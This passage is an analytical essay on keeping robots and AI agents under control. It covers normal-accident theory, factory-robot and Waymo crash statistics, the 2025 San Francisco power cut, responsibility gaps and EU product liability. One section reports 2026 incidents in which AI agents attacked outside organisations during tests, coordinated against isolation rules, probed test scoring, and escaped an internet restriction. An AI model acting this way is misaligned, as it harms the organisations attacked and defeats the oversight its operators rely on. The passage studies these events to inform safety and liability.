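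The group admits that nobody can yet predict how such robots will evolve, though weather forecasts show that a prediction can be useful without being right in every detail. Giving the robots safe goals is also unreliable, because a later mutation may remove those goals, so somebody would have to check every new generation. Robots might even evolve to stop reporting what they do, so the group suggests fitting them with something like an aircraft's flight recorder.

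The most convincing proposal from Eiben and colleagues is the one that depends least on prediction. Robots would reproduce only in a central workshop, where people could count them, limit how many were built each day, test the new ones and shut the whole process down. Eiben and colleagues think it conceivable, though very unlikely, that robots would find another way to reproduce, so they also suggest controlling the supply of some ingredient that every robot needs. At present that would be easy, because robots cannot make their own batteries and people could withhold them.

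## How often do robots and AI agents escape control in practice?

Robots that evolve and reproduce in a workshop hardly exist yet, so nobody knows whether the workshop would contain them. There are records of how three other kinds of machine have behaved. Factories have used robot arms since about 1961, Waymo has carried the public in driverless cars since 2020, and AI companies have recently begun to run hundreds of agents. The arms work in fenced areas on factory floors, the cars in parts of cities, and the agents on computers connected to the internet, so each setting is more open than the last.

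"Escapes" are hard to count because people can lose control of a system whose parts mostly work as designed. In the 1980s, Charles Perrow explained this loss of control by the way the parts interact, and Lisanne Bainbridge explained it by the effects of automation on the people who supervise it.

### Small faults that combine

Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, built his theory around the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but it then stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours.

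A light in the control room went off when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had actually closed. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

Each fault was ordinary, and the plant could have survived any one of them alone. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two properties of the plant made the combination so dangerous. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. The second, tight coupling, means that each event soon causes the next and nobody can pause the process to think. For example, a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat even after operators shut the reactor down.

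A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff may still have a week to fix an unexpected mix-up over exam rooms. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can easily follow how its parts interact. Perrow thought that a system that was both complex and tightly coupled would eventually have an accident that nobody could have prevented by design. He called such accidents "normal" because he considered them inevitable, even if rare. Extra safety devices might not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

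He also thought such systems made contradictory demands on management. Staff facing an unfamiliar problem need freedom to improvise, but a process that leaves no time for discussion needs strict central rules.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations manage both central control and local decision-making. They studied air traffic control, nuclear power stations and naval aircraft carriers, which had far fewer disasters than Perrow's theory led the group to expect. On a carrier, officers give the orders in quiet periods, but when the deck is busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. These organisations also train constantly, keep backups and treat small mistakes as warnings.

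The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because twenty years without a disaster do not refute Perrow's claim that one will eventually happen. This is also a weakness of his theory, since it is hard to say what would refute it. The political scientist Scott Sagan found a better test in the history of American nuclear weapons. None had ever gone off by accident, but the records he searched contained many close calls, and he concluded that the safety record owed more to luck than the Berkeley group's theory would suggest.

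In a 1982 book, Daniel Ford blamed the Three Mile Island accident on cost-cutting and weak regulation, which better management could presumably have corrected. Perrow later reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which faults combine even though everyone tries hard to be safe.

### What automation leaves to people

Designers of many systems rely on a person to step in when the machine cannot handle a situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

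Designers automate whatever they know how to, so operators get what remains, including the emergencies nobody could program for. Operators also have to watch the machine in case it goes wrong, and people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. When operators take over, they need time to work out what the process has been doing.

Operators get less practice as a machine improves. An operator who has to correct a process by hand once an hour does so about 2,000 times in a working year and becomes good at it. If engineers improve the machine until it needs her once a year, she will have had almost no practice when the difficult case arrives. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

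In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the human supervisor behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. A more attentive supervisor might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had given a person the kind of task that Bainbridge expected people to do badly.

### Factory robots

Industrial robots kill few people, and the deaths usually don't involve a robot behaving strangely. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a 1984 case in which a robot crushed a die-casting operator against a steel safety bar. The operator had 15 years' experience in the trade and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks before. The robot's job was to move castings from one machine to another. A robot like that can kill a person standing behind it just by making its next movement, without malfunctioning or having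 any aim of its own.

Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched official records and found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. That is about 1.6 a year, out of more than 5,000 annual deaths from injuries at work. Most of the 41 died when a stationary robot struck them, often while they were maintaining it.

American factories had roughly a quarter of a million robots by 2017 and far fewer in 1992, so the rate was about one death a year for every 100,000 robots. *OUTPUT*, an article on robots in art, cites an industry estimate of 2.5 to 3.5 million industrial robots in use worldwide around 2021. At the American rate, those robots would kill 25 to 35 people a year. The real number could be quite different, because safety practice varies between countries.

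Injuries are more common. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which a robot injured an operator, 355 of them in manufacturing. Since manufacturers used 89 per cent of the country's industrial robots, they had about three times as many recorded accidents per robot as other businesses. A closed setting is therefore not always safer, because factory robots are strong and fast, and somebody has to go inside the fence to repair them.

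Perrow classed most manufacturing as simple and loosely coupled, so these figures are roughly what his theory would predict. An accident in one robot's cell usually doesn't spread to the rest of the factory. The people in charge failed to foresee where a worker would stand, but they still control the factory.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Driverless cars have the best statistics of the three, mainly because Waymo publishes how far its cars drive. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and other Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more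 common than among human drivers.

Waymo employees wrote that study of the company's cars, using its own mileage data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a more independent check, because it was written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. However, it also had to use Waymo's mileage data, and it is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

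Teoh and colleagues' main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. American regulators required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had travelled about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same urban areas had travelled about 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

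| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). The Austin figure means little because it comes from two crashes. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the smaller gap in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in judging which crashes people would report to the police.

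The result depends heavily on the decision to ignore minor crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and counting all of them would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Teoh and colleagues dismissed 308 of these crashes, and Waymo's rate would reach the human one only if they had been wrong about at least 139 of them. Across all companies, they found a mention of police involvement in only 16 per cent of the crashes they dismissed. If the same share applied to Waymo and those crashes were counted, its rate would still be about 44 per cent below the human one. Bias in how they judged the crashes is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

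The evidence about injuries is a little weaker. Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to hurt. The study shows almost nothing about deaths. Human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

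Nobody can make this comparison for the other companies because they have to report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported to the police. In one crash in 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell whether 41 crashes is a good record or a terrible one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the kinds of crash the driverless companies have, but this method cannot show how often they crash.

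Even estimates of total mileage require guesswork. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate Waymo's total by drawing a straight line between two mileage milestones the company had publicized. The result, about 170 million miles by December 2025, was close to the 170.7 million that Waymo later reported.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars began to stop in the road, some in the middle of intersections, while other drivers swerved around them.

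The cars were designed to treat a crossing with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out, these requests arrived faster than people could answer them, so cars had to wait for a reply.

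Stopping to ask an assistant is a sensible precaution for one car on an ordinary day, but during the power cut 829 Waymo cars were sharing the same assistants and streets, so a delay for one car could hold up others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that treating each car as independent may make such a jam hard to clear. Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. These interactions are close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity, although the coupling was looser than in a reactor because most of the cars could wait without hurting anyone.

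*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another stood in the way of fire engines going to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

Waymo told regulators that its cars had stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of almost twice per car. In 96 per cent of these cases the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it, which leaves about 64 in which someone may have had to. Details of how long the stops lasted and where they happened were unavailable because Waymo had asked the regulator to keep them confidential.

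Bainbridge's argument applies to the remote assistants. Waymo's cars handled the ordinary driving and left the doubtful cases to people, and on that Saturday the doubtful cases came all at once. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests early on and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This looks like the error Merton described of assuming that what worked before will work again.

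The problem was also foreseeable. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. After December, Waymo changed its software to give the cars more information about power cuts. At a city hearing described in SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the company apologised and agreed that it relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars. The transport agency wants regulators to require emergency plans and joint exercises, which resemble the training the Berkeley group saw on aircraft carriers.

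None of this affects Waymo's crash rate. As Streetsblog notes, the IIHS comparison covers only collisions, so it leaves out cars that block emergency vehicles or pass stopped school buses. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on ordinary days and still fail all at once if its cars, unlike human drivers, all stop to ask the same office for advice.

### AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI began to contain them only then, a week after the attack had ended. Wiener described this problem, in which an operator has a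 working off switch but doesn't know it is time to use it.

METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published an independent investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

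A person who spent 30 seconds on each of those messages would have needed about 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to read them all. Human supervisors would therefore have needed an automatic way to pick out the messages that mattered.

Although 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, the incident is better counted as one failure than as a 58 per cent escape rate, because the agents were in contact with each other and their decisions to join were not independent. In Čapek's play, the factory manager realised too late that identical robots are easy to unite. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart but did not succeed.

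On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, that Anthropic had configured them wrongly, and that they involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. A model assigned to break into systems in a test may do what its testers asked but attack the wrong target. In that case, the testers' mistake in setting the boundary matters at least as much as the model's aims.

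Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work on its most capable models.

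These reports show that such incidents happen, but not how often, because nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows how many agent runs ended without trouble in the same months. The companies also report on themselves, and one that checks its logs carefully may look worse than one that doesn't because it will find more incidents. Anthropic's break-ins began in April and became public at the end of July, so there may be other incidents that nobody has yet noticed or announced.

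The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has come closer to measuring a rate. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs it examined, or 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. The percentage doesn't show how serious the actions were.

The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, and found a higher rate of a much more serious action. The Next Web reported in September that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were simulated, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off, whereas the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore does not show how often Astra makes such attacks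 in ordinary use.

The difference between the two models is still worrying, though it could have two causes. Astra may go outside its task to attempt an attack more often than Sol, or it may try equally often and succeed more because it is more skilled. Counting failed attacks as well as completed ones would help to separate these explanations.

### Does a narrow setting explain the better record?

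The figures for robots and AI agents measure different things, so they don't show that robots are under control and agents are not. Waymo's driverless cars had one countable crash for every 780,000 miles, and the UK institute found an unsanctioned action in about one run in twelve. Testers often choose difficult or tempting tasks to provoke failures, whereas Waymo's cars were in ordinary service. An unsanctioned action may also be harmless, and a car may crash while under perfect control.

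Waymo also chooses where its cars drive, which could make the comparison with people unfair. Teoh and colleagues accept that limited operating areas may explain some of the difference. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in their study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8 per cent of those of human drivers. This suggests Waymo drove more on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe, but neither Waymo nor the government publishes mileage by speed limit.

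Other evidence suggests that the setting explains only part of Waymo's advantage. The choice of cities hardly matters, since weighting the human rates by how far Waymo drove in each city lowers the advantage only from 68 to about 67 per cent. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers did, so it doesn't seem to have confined its cars to daylight. Earlier studies used different methods and found crash rates 64 and 55 per cent lower than human drivers', at a time when the cars covered much less ground. If the advantage had come mainly from easy streets, it should have shrunk as Waymo expanded. Waymo has since started using freeways, so a later comparison can test this further.

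Restricting where a robot operates is itself a way to control it, so in that respect the narrow setting doesn't distort the record. A Waymo car can reject a trip outside its mapped area, request help from a person or stop at the side of the road. The company can also suspend the whole service, as it did at 5:55 p.m. on the day of the power cut. Reports to the city about driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., so even a suspension takes time to work.

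A factory robot bolted to the floor cannot unbolt itself or open the gate in its fence. An AI agent is confined only if somebody builds a boundary in software, such as a closed network or a list of permitted sites. The agents in the July attack were skilled at breaking into computer systems, and their own enclosure was a computer system. A software boundary is therefore a weaker safeguard against a hacking agent than a fence is against a robot arm, and it is probably weakest against the most capable agents.

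## Who is responsible when nobody foresaw the harm?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but someone should presumably be held responsible. Philosophers have discussed such cases since 2004, using the example of a robot dog that runs across a room and knocks down a child.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from AIBO, a toy dog sold by Sony since 1999 that could learn words and new ways of walking. Matthias imagines a more advanced dog that keeps adjusting its walk and finds that galloping saves battery power. While galloping around a flat, it collides with a small child and injures him. *On the influence of symbols and myths in the responsibility ascription problem* (Mudry, Degallier and Billard) retells the story so that the dog decides by itself that running is the best way to cross a carpet. In both versions the dog is working properly, and nobody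 programmed it to run there.

### From lost prediction to lost responsibility

Matthias explains that responsibility for ordinary machines depends on the user manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, so a user who follows it can decide what happens and is responsible for the result. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is responsible.

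No manual could have described the dog's gallop, because the dog worked it out after the family had switched it on. Matthias's argument about such machines runs as follows:

1. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so neither its makers nor its users can predict what it will do.
2. People who cannot predict what a machine will do cannot control it.
3. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they can control.
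4. Therefore it is unjust to hold the makers or users responsible for what the machine does.
5. Nobody else is available to hold responsible, so there is a responsibility gap.

One reply to the first step is that makers can predict how such machines perform on average. Matthias answers that they still cannot be sure how any particular machine will perform. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make some mistakes, so its designer must allow them.

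Matthias accepts that accidents for which nobody is responsible are not new. A radio signal can take 20 minutes to reach Mars, so if a rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician steering it from Earth. Taxes or insurance cover the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

The second step is the weakest because control does not always need prediction, as the thermostat shows. Even without predicting when the dog would run or controlling the gallop itself, its makers could have limited how hard it could hit anyone by capping its speed or making it stop near obstacles. Marino and Tamburrini note that the scope of a person's moral duties depends heavily on what "control" means.

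Matthias also argues that people can't realistically do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot manage tasks such as controlling traffic or diagnosing cancer where no specialist is available. That need may excuse a rural clinic that uses an imperfect test, but it does not excuse a toymaker. A toy dog with a fixed walk would cross carpets badly and need charging more often, but most families could accept that. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate question, though it may be the main one for the child's parents.

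### Liability without control

Marino and Tamburrini reject the third step as a general rule. They accept that people usually treat control as a condition of moral responsibility, but courts often make people pay for harm they did not control. Parents may have to pay for what their children break, pet owners for what their pets do and factory owners for damage their workers cause. Producers may have to pay under the principle *ubi commoda ibi incommoda* (whoever takes the benefits also bears the burdens). On this principle, the dog's maker owes the child compensation because it profits from selling learning dogs, even if no engineer could have predicted the gallop.

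The profit principle is a better answer to Matthias than the comparison with parents. As Marino and Tamburrini describe the law, parents are liable if they have failed to educate or supervise a child properly, which is something they could control. The profit principle requires no such failure. It also gives the maker a reason to build a safer dog.

Somebody still has to decide which harms society can accept and how to share out the compensation. Marino and Tamburrini want roboticists to help by assessing the risks and benefits of each use, but they think a wider public should also take part in the decision. The decision is partly about who gains from the robots and who can afford them.

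They conclude that learning robots create no responsibility gap, which is more than their argument supports. They accept that a lack of control can still mean nobody is morally responsible. Even if an insurer paid the child's hospital bill within a week, the parents might still want to know whether anybody had done wrong.

The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 shows that the party that pays for a harm may not be the one blamed for it. Uber reached a settlement with members of her family within weeks. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, but the supervisor behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at a phone, but she had not designed her job. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because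 the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that the gap in blame is a reason not to use some weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender, which would be a war crime if a human pilot did it.

Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the aircraft itself could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a system that chooses for itself will sometimes do what they did not intend. The officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The aircraft chose it, but Sparrow thought it could not be responsible, because a machine cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. He compared such weapons to child soldiers,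 who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not fully responsible themselves. He believed that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

The weakest part of this argument concerns the officer. If she knows that the aircraft sometimes bombs people who are surrendering and sends it anyway, people can blame her for risking their lives. Sparrow answers that it is unfair to hold her responsible for a decision she did not make, but one can blame her for recklessness without treating her as if she had picked out the soldiers herself. How much blame she deserves would depend on how often the aircraft made such mistakes and what else she could have sent.

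The same reasoning applies to the robot dog, although the harm is much smaller. Its makers decided to sell families a machine whose walk would change in ways they had not tested, even though they did not mean for it to run into the child.

### Different gaps need different remedies

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that "the responsibility gap" is four separate problems. Matthias had described what they call the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for the harm. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain what happened, as when the dog's engineers can't tell the parents why it ran. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain a decision to citizens. For example, a city that put robot dogs in its parks might be unable to tell residents why the dogs chased some of them.

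The last is the active responsibility gap, in which people do not know or care enough about their duty to prevent harm. The company may have had one team for the dog's legs and another for its learning program, and neither may have thought it was their job to consider toddlers. This gap exists before any accident, and the company could close it by giving one person that job. Better explanations of the dog's behaviour would help with accountability but might show that nobody was to blame.

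Klenk and Sand (2020), in *Prometheus' Legacy*, also want more attention to duties that come before the harm. They think philosophers of technology concentrate too much on whom to blame. They argue that if every new technology adds responsibilities and people can carry only so many, people would eventually have to stop developing technology, just as someone who keeps promising to meet different friends on the same evening must at some point stop promising. They consider such a halt absurd, so they would first ask what problem a technology is supposed to solve and whether technology is the right way to solve it.

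The argument about a halt isn't decisive, because a new technology can also relieve people of duties. A smoke alarm lets a household sleep without anyone keeping watch. Klenk and Sand admit that technology might keep up with the responsibilities it creates, but think this too uncertain to rely on. Their opening question is useful even without the argument, since it may lead a family that mainly wants company for a toddler to decide that it doesn't need a dog that gallops.

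### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have asked for "meaningful human control" over them, often without defining it. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control:

- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
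- *Tracing*: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

The robot dog fails the tracking condition. Its makers and the parents would all put a child's safety above battery life, but the dog responded only to the battery. It may fail the tracing condition too, if nobody at the company understood how its walk could change and the parents thought they were buying a harmless toy.

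Neither condition requires anyone to predict the dog's movements. A dog that slowed down whenever a person was near could satisfy the first condition even if its route across the carpet surprised everybody. The proposal is a good reply to Matthias because it replaces a kind of control that nobody can have over a learning machine with one that designers can work towards.

The tracking condition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. Parents may want a slow dog while an older child wants a fast one, and the condition doesn't determine whose reasons should count. A company could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by training one junior employee and naming her as the responsible person. She would be another moral crumple zone unless she had the power to stop the dog's release.

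### Are some gaps welcome?

The Irish philosopher John Danaher has defended both sides of this question. In 2016 he warned of a "retribution gap". People who have suffered harm want to punish someone, and if robots cause more of the harm, victims may find no suitable target or punish an innocent person.

In 2022, however, Danaher argued that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when they face tragic choices, in which every option seriously wrongs somebody. Suppose two patients will die without a ventilator and a hospital has only one. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, even if she chose as well as anyone could. Letting a machine choose could spare her that guilt, which Danaher considers a real benefit to be weighed against the drawbacks of delegating the choice.

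Danaher's case for responsibility gaps is deliberately narrow. The robot dog's makers faced no tragic choice, since they could have protected both the child and the battery fairly well by having the dog walk slowly near people. Even in the hospital, somebody has to decide how the machine will rank patients, so the hard choice may just move from the doctor at night to a committee months earlier. That could still be an improvement, because a committee has time to think and consult others.

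### Is there a gap at all?

Some writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that one would appear only if people chose to accept learning machines for which nobody has to answer, and that they can refuse. Daniel Tigard points out that responsibility takes several forms, such as giving an explanation or making amends, so people usually have some suitable response even where ordinary blame does not fit.

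Mudry and colleagues think a robot cannot be responsible because it has no free will, so its creator and user share the responsibility as they would for any other machine. The creator answers for what the robot makes possible and the user for how they use it. When a dog hurts somebody, people may have it put down, but they ask whether the owner is morally responsible, not the dog. Mudry and colleagues say people treat robots differently because they see them as human, partly under the influence of old myths. They also cite research in which people held more autonomous robots more responsible.

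Their rule identifies the right people but gives no way to divide responsibility between them, which is what the maker and the parents would argue about. It also doesn't fully answer Matthias, who never claimed that the robot was responsible, only that the people might not be.

Those who deny the gap are probably right about the robot dog. Anyone could have foreseen that a robot with a changing walk might bump into a child at home, even though nobody foresaw this particular run. A real gap in blame would require a kind of accident that nobody could have foreseen. For example, the dog might learn to keep its battery warm by lying against a boiler's air vent, and the blocked boiler might fill the flat with carbon monoxide. If careful engineers would never have thought of this, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Such cases may be much rarer than unpredictable movements.

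### What EU law does with the robot dog

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly counts software as a product. Its preamble describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly, which is close to Marino and Tamburrini's reasoning.

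The new rules cover products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", and the old directive covers only products from before 9 December. Read literally, a robot dog first sold on that day would have come under neither directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

If the family's robot dog is covered and the parents claim on the child's behalf, they must prove that the dog was defective, that the child was injured and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning. A child knocked down by a galloping robot dog therefore probably has a claim, but a child who trips over a slow one may not. The European Union states in the preamble that a manufacturer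 who gives a product the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The preamble guides the courts but does not override the articles, so the parents would still have to prove a defect.

A warning in the manual would not free the maker from liability, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker also couldn't easily object that the child ran in front of the dog, since foreseeable use includes the way children behave. If the parents had left the dog running beside a toddler, this would probably not reduce what the maker owed the child, because compensation can be reduced for the injured person's own fault but not for a third party's. National law might still let the maker recover some of the money from the parents.

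Proving the defect could be hard if the evidence is inside a neural network. The maker may have to disclose relevant evidence, and if it fails to, the court must presume that the dog was defective. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, the parents need to show only that a defect is likely, without explaining how the dog's software works. The maker can try to disprove the presumption.

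The manufacturer might argue that the dog was safe when it left the shop and learned to gallop later. Under the directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, which includes software it can still update. Matthias thought that manufacturers lose responsibility as the machine learns, but the directive keeps them liable for as long as they can change its software.

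A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge anyone could obtain, so the defect must have been unforeseeable, not merely unforeseen by the manufacturer. The defence would probably fail for the dog, because engineers have known for decades that learning robots find unexpected ways to move. It might succeed for the blocked boiler, though member states can keep or adopt rules that exclude the defence for some products.

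The date of sale may matter less for a machine that learns. According to the preamble, if continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the law should treat it as a product newly put on the market. A modification is normally substantial if it increases the danger and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment. A robot dog sold in 2025 that teaches itself to gallop in 2027 might therefore come under the new rules, although no court has yet had to decide this.

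EU countries also have to put the directive into national law, and a person generally can't enforce it against a private company until they do. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, while ten others had published drafts. Ireland had promised to meet the 9 December deadline but had published no draft when the law firm Matheson wrote *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

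### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only people, and mainly for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. In another of Matthias's examples, a learning lift keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great financial cost. He could not claim for that loss under the directive. Hugging Face could not claim for an attack like the one in July either, because it is a company.

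In Germany, a family is liable if its pet dog knocks down a neighbour's child, even if the family did nothing wrong. If its robot dog does the same, the neighbours generally have to show that the family was careless, or claim against the manufacturer. Marino and Tamburrini's comparison with pet owners is therefore, at least in Germany, more a proposal for what the law could be than a description of how it treats robots.

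A second EU law, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped people who sue a careless user or company. Under the proposal, described in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. They could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In 2020 the Parliament had asked for a stricter rule that would have made operators of high-risk systems liable even when they were not at fault.

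Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the European Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the AI liability proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. A committee of the Parliament also called the proposal premature and unnecessary. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice to 6 October 2025. People who sue the user of an AI system therefore still depend on each country's ordinary fault rules.

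Britain may move closer to the EU's rules for manufacturers. The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes counting software and AI systems as products and letting courts presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to make final recommendations to Parliament late that year. Until Parliament changes the law, claims against British manufacturers depend on a 1987 act written with physical goods in mind.

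## How should people decide when they cannot foresee the outcome?

Liability law mostly settles who pays after a machine has hurt somebody. The makers of a robot dog have to decide earlier, and with less knowledge, whether to sell it. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several rules for such decisions. The rules differ mainly in who has to prove what, and in how much weight they give to whether people can correct a mistake.

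### Jonas on the duty to know

Older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, mostly concern people who live at the same time and deal with each other directly. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that such rules were enough while human power was small. A Greek fisherman could not empty the sea, and nobody blamed him for effects that appeared long after his death. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, add up over time and are often irreversible. Each generation therefore acts in conditions that no earlier one faced, so experience is a poor guide.

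Jonas concluded that people have a duty to find out what their technology will do. He wrote of an action with such effects, "Ignorance no longer provides it with an alibi." But he thought people could never fully meet this duty, because they learn how to build things faster than they learn to predict the effects. He therefore counted admitting ignorance as part of the duty and considered it a reason for restraint.

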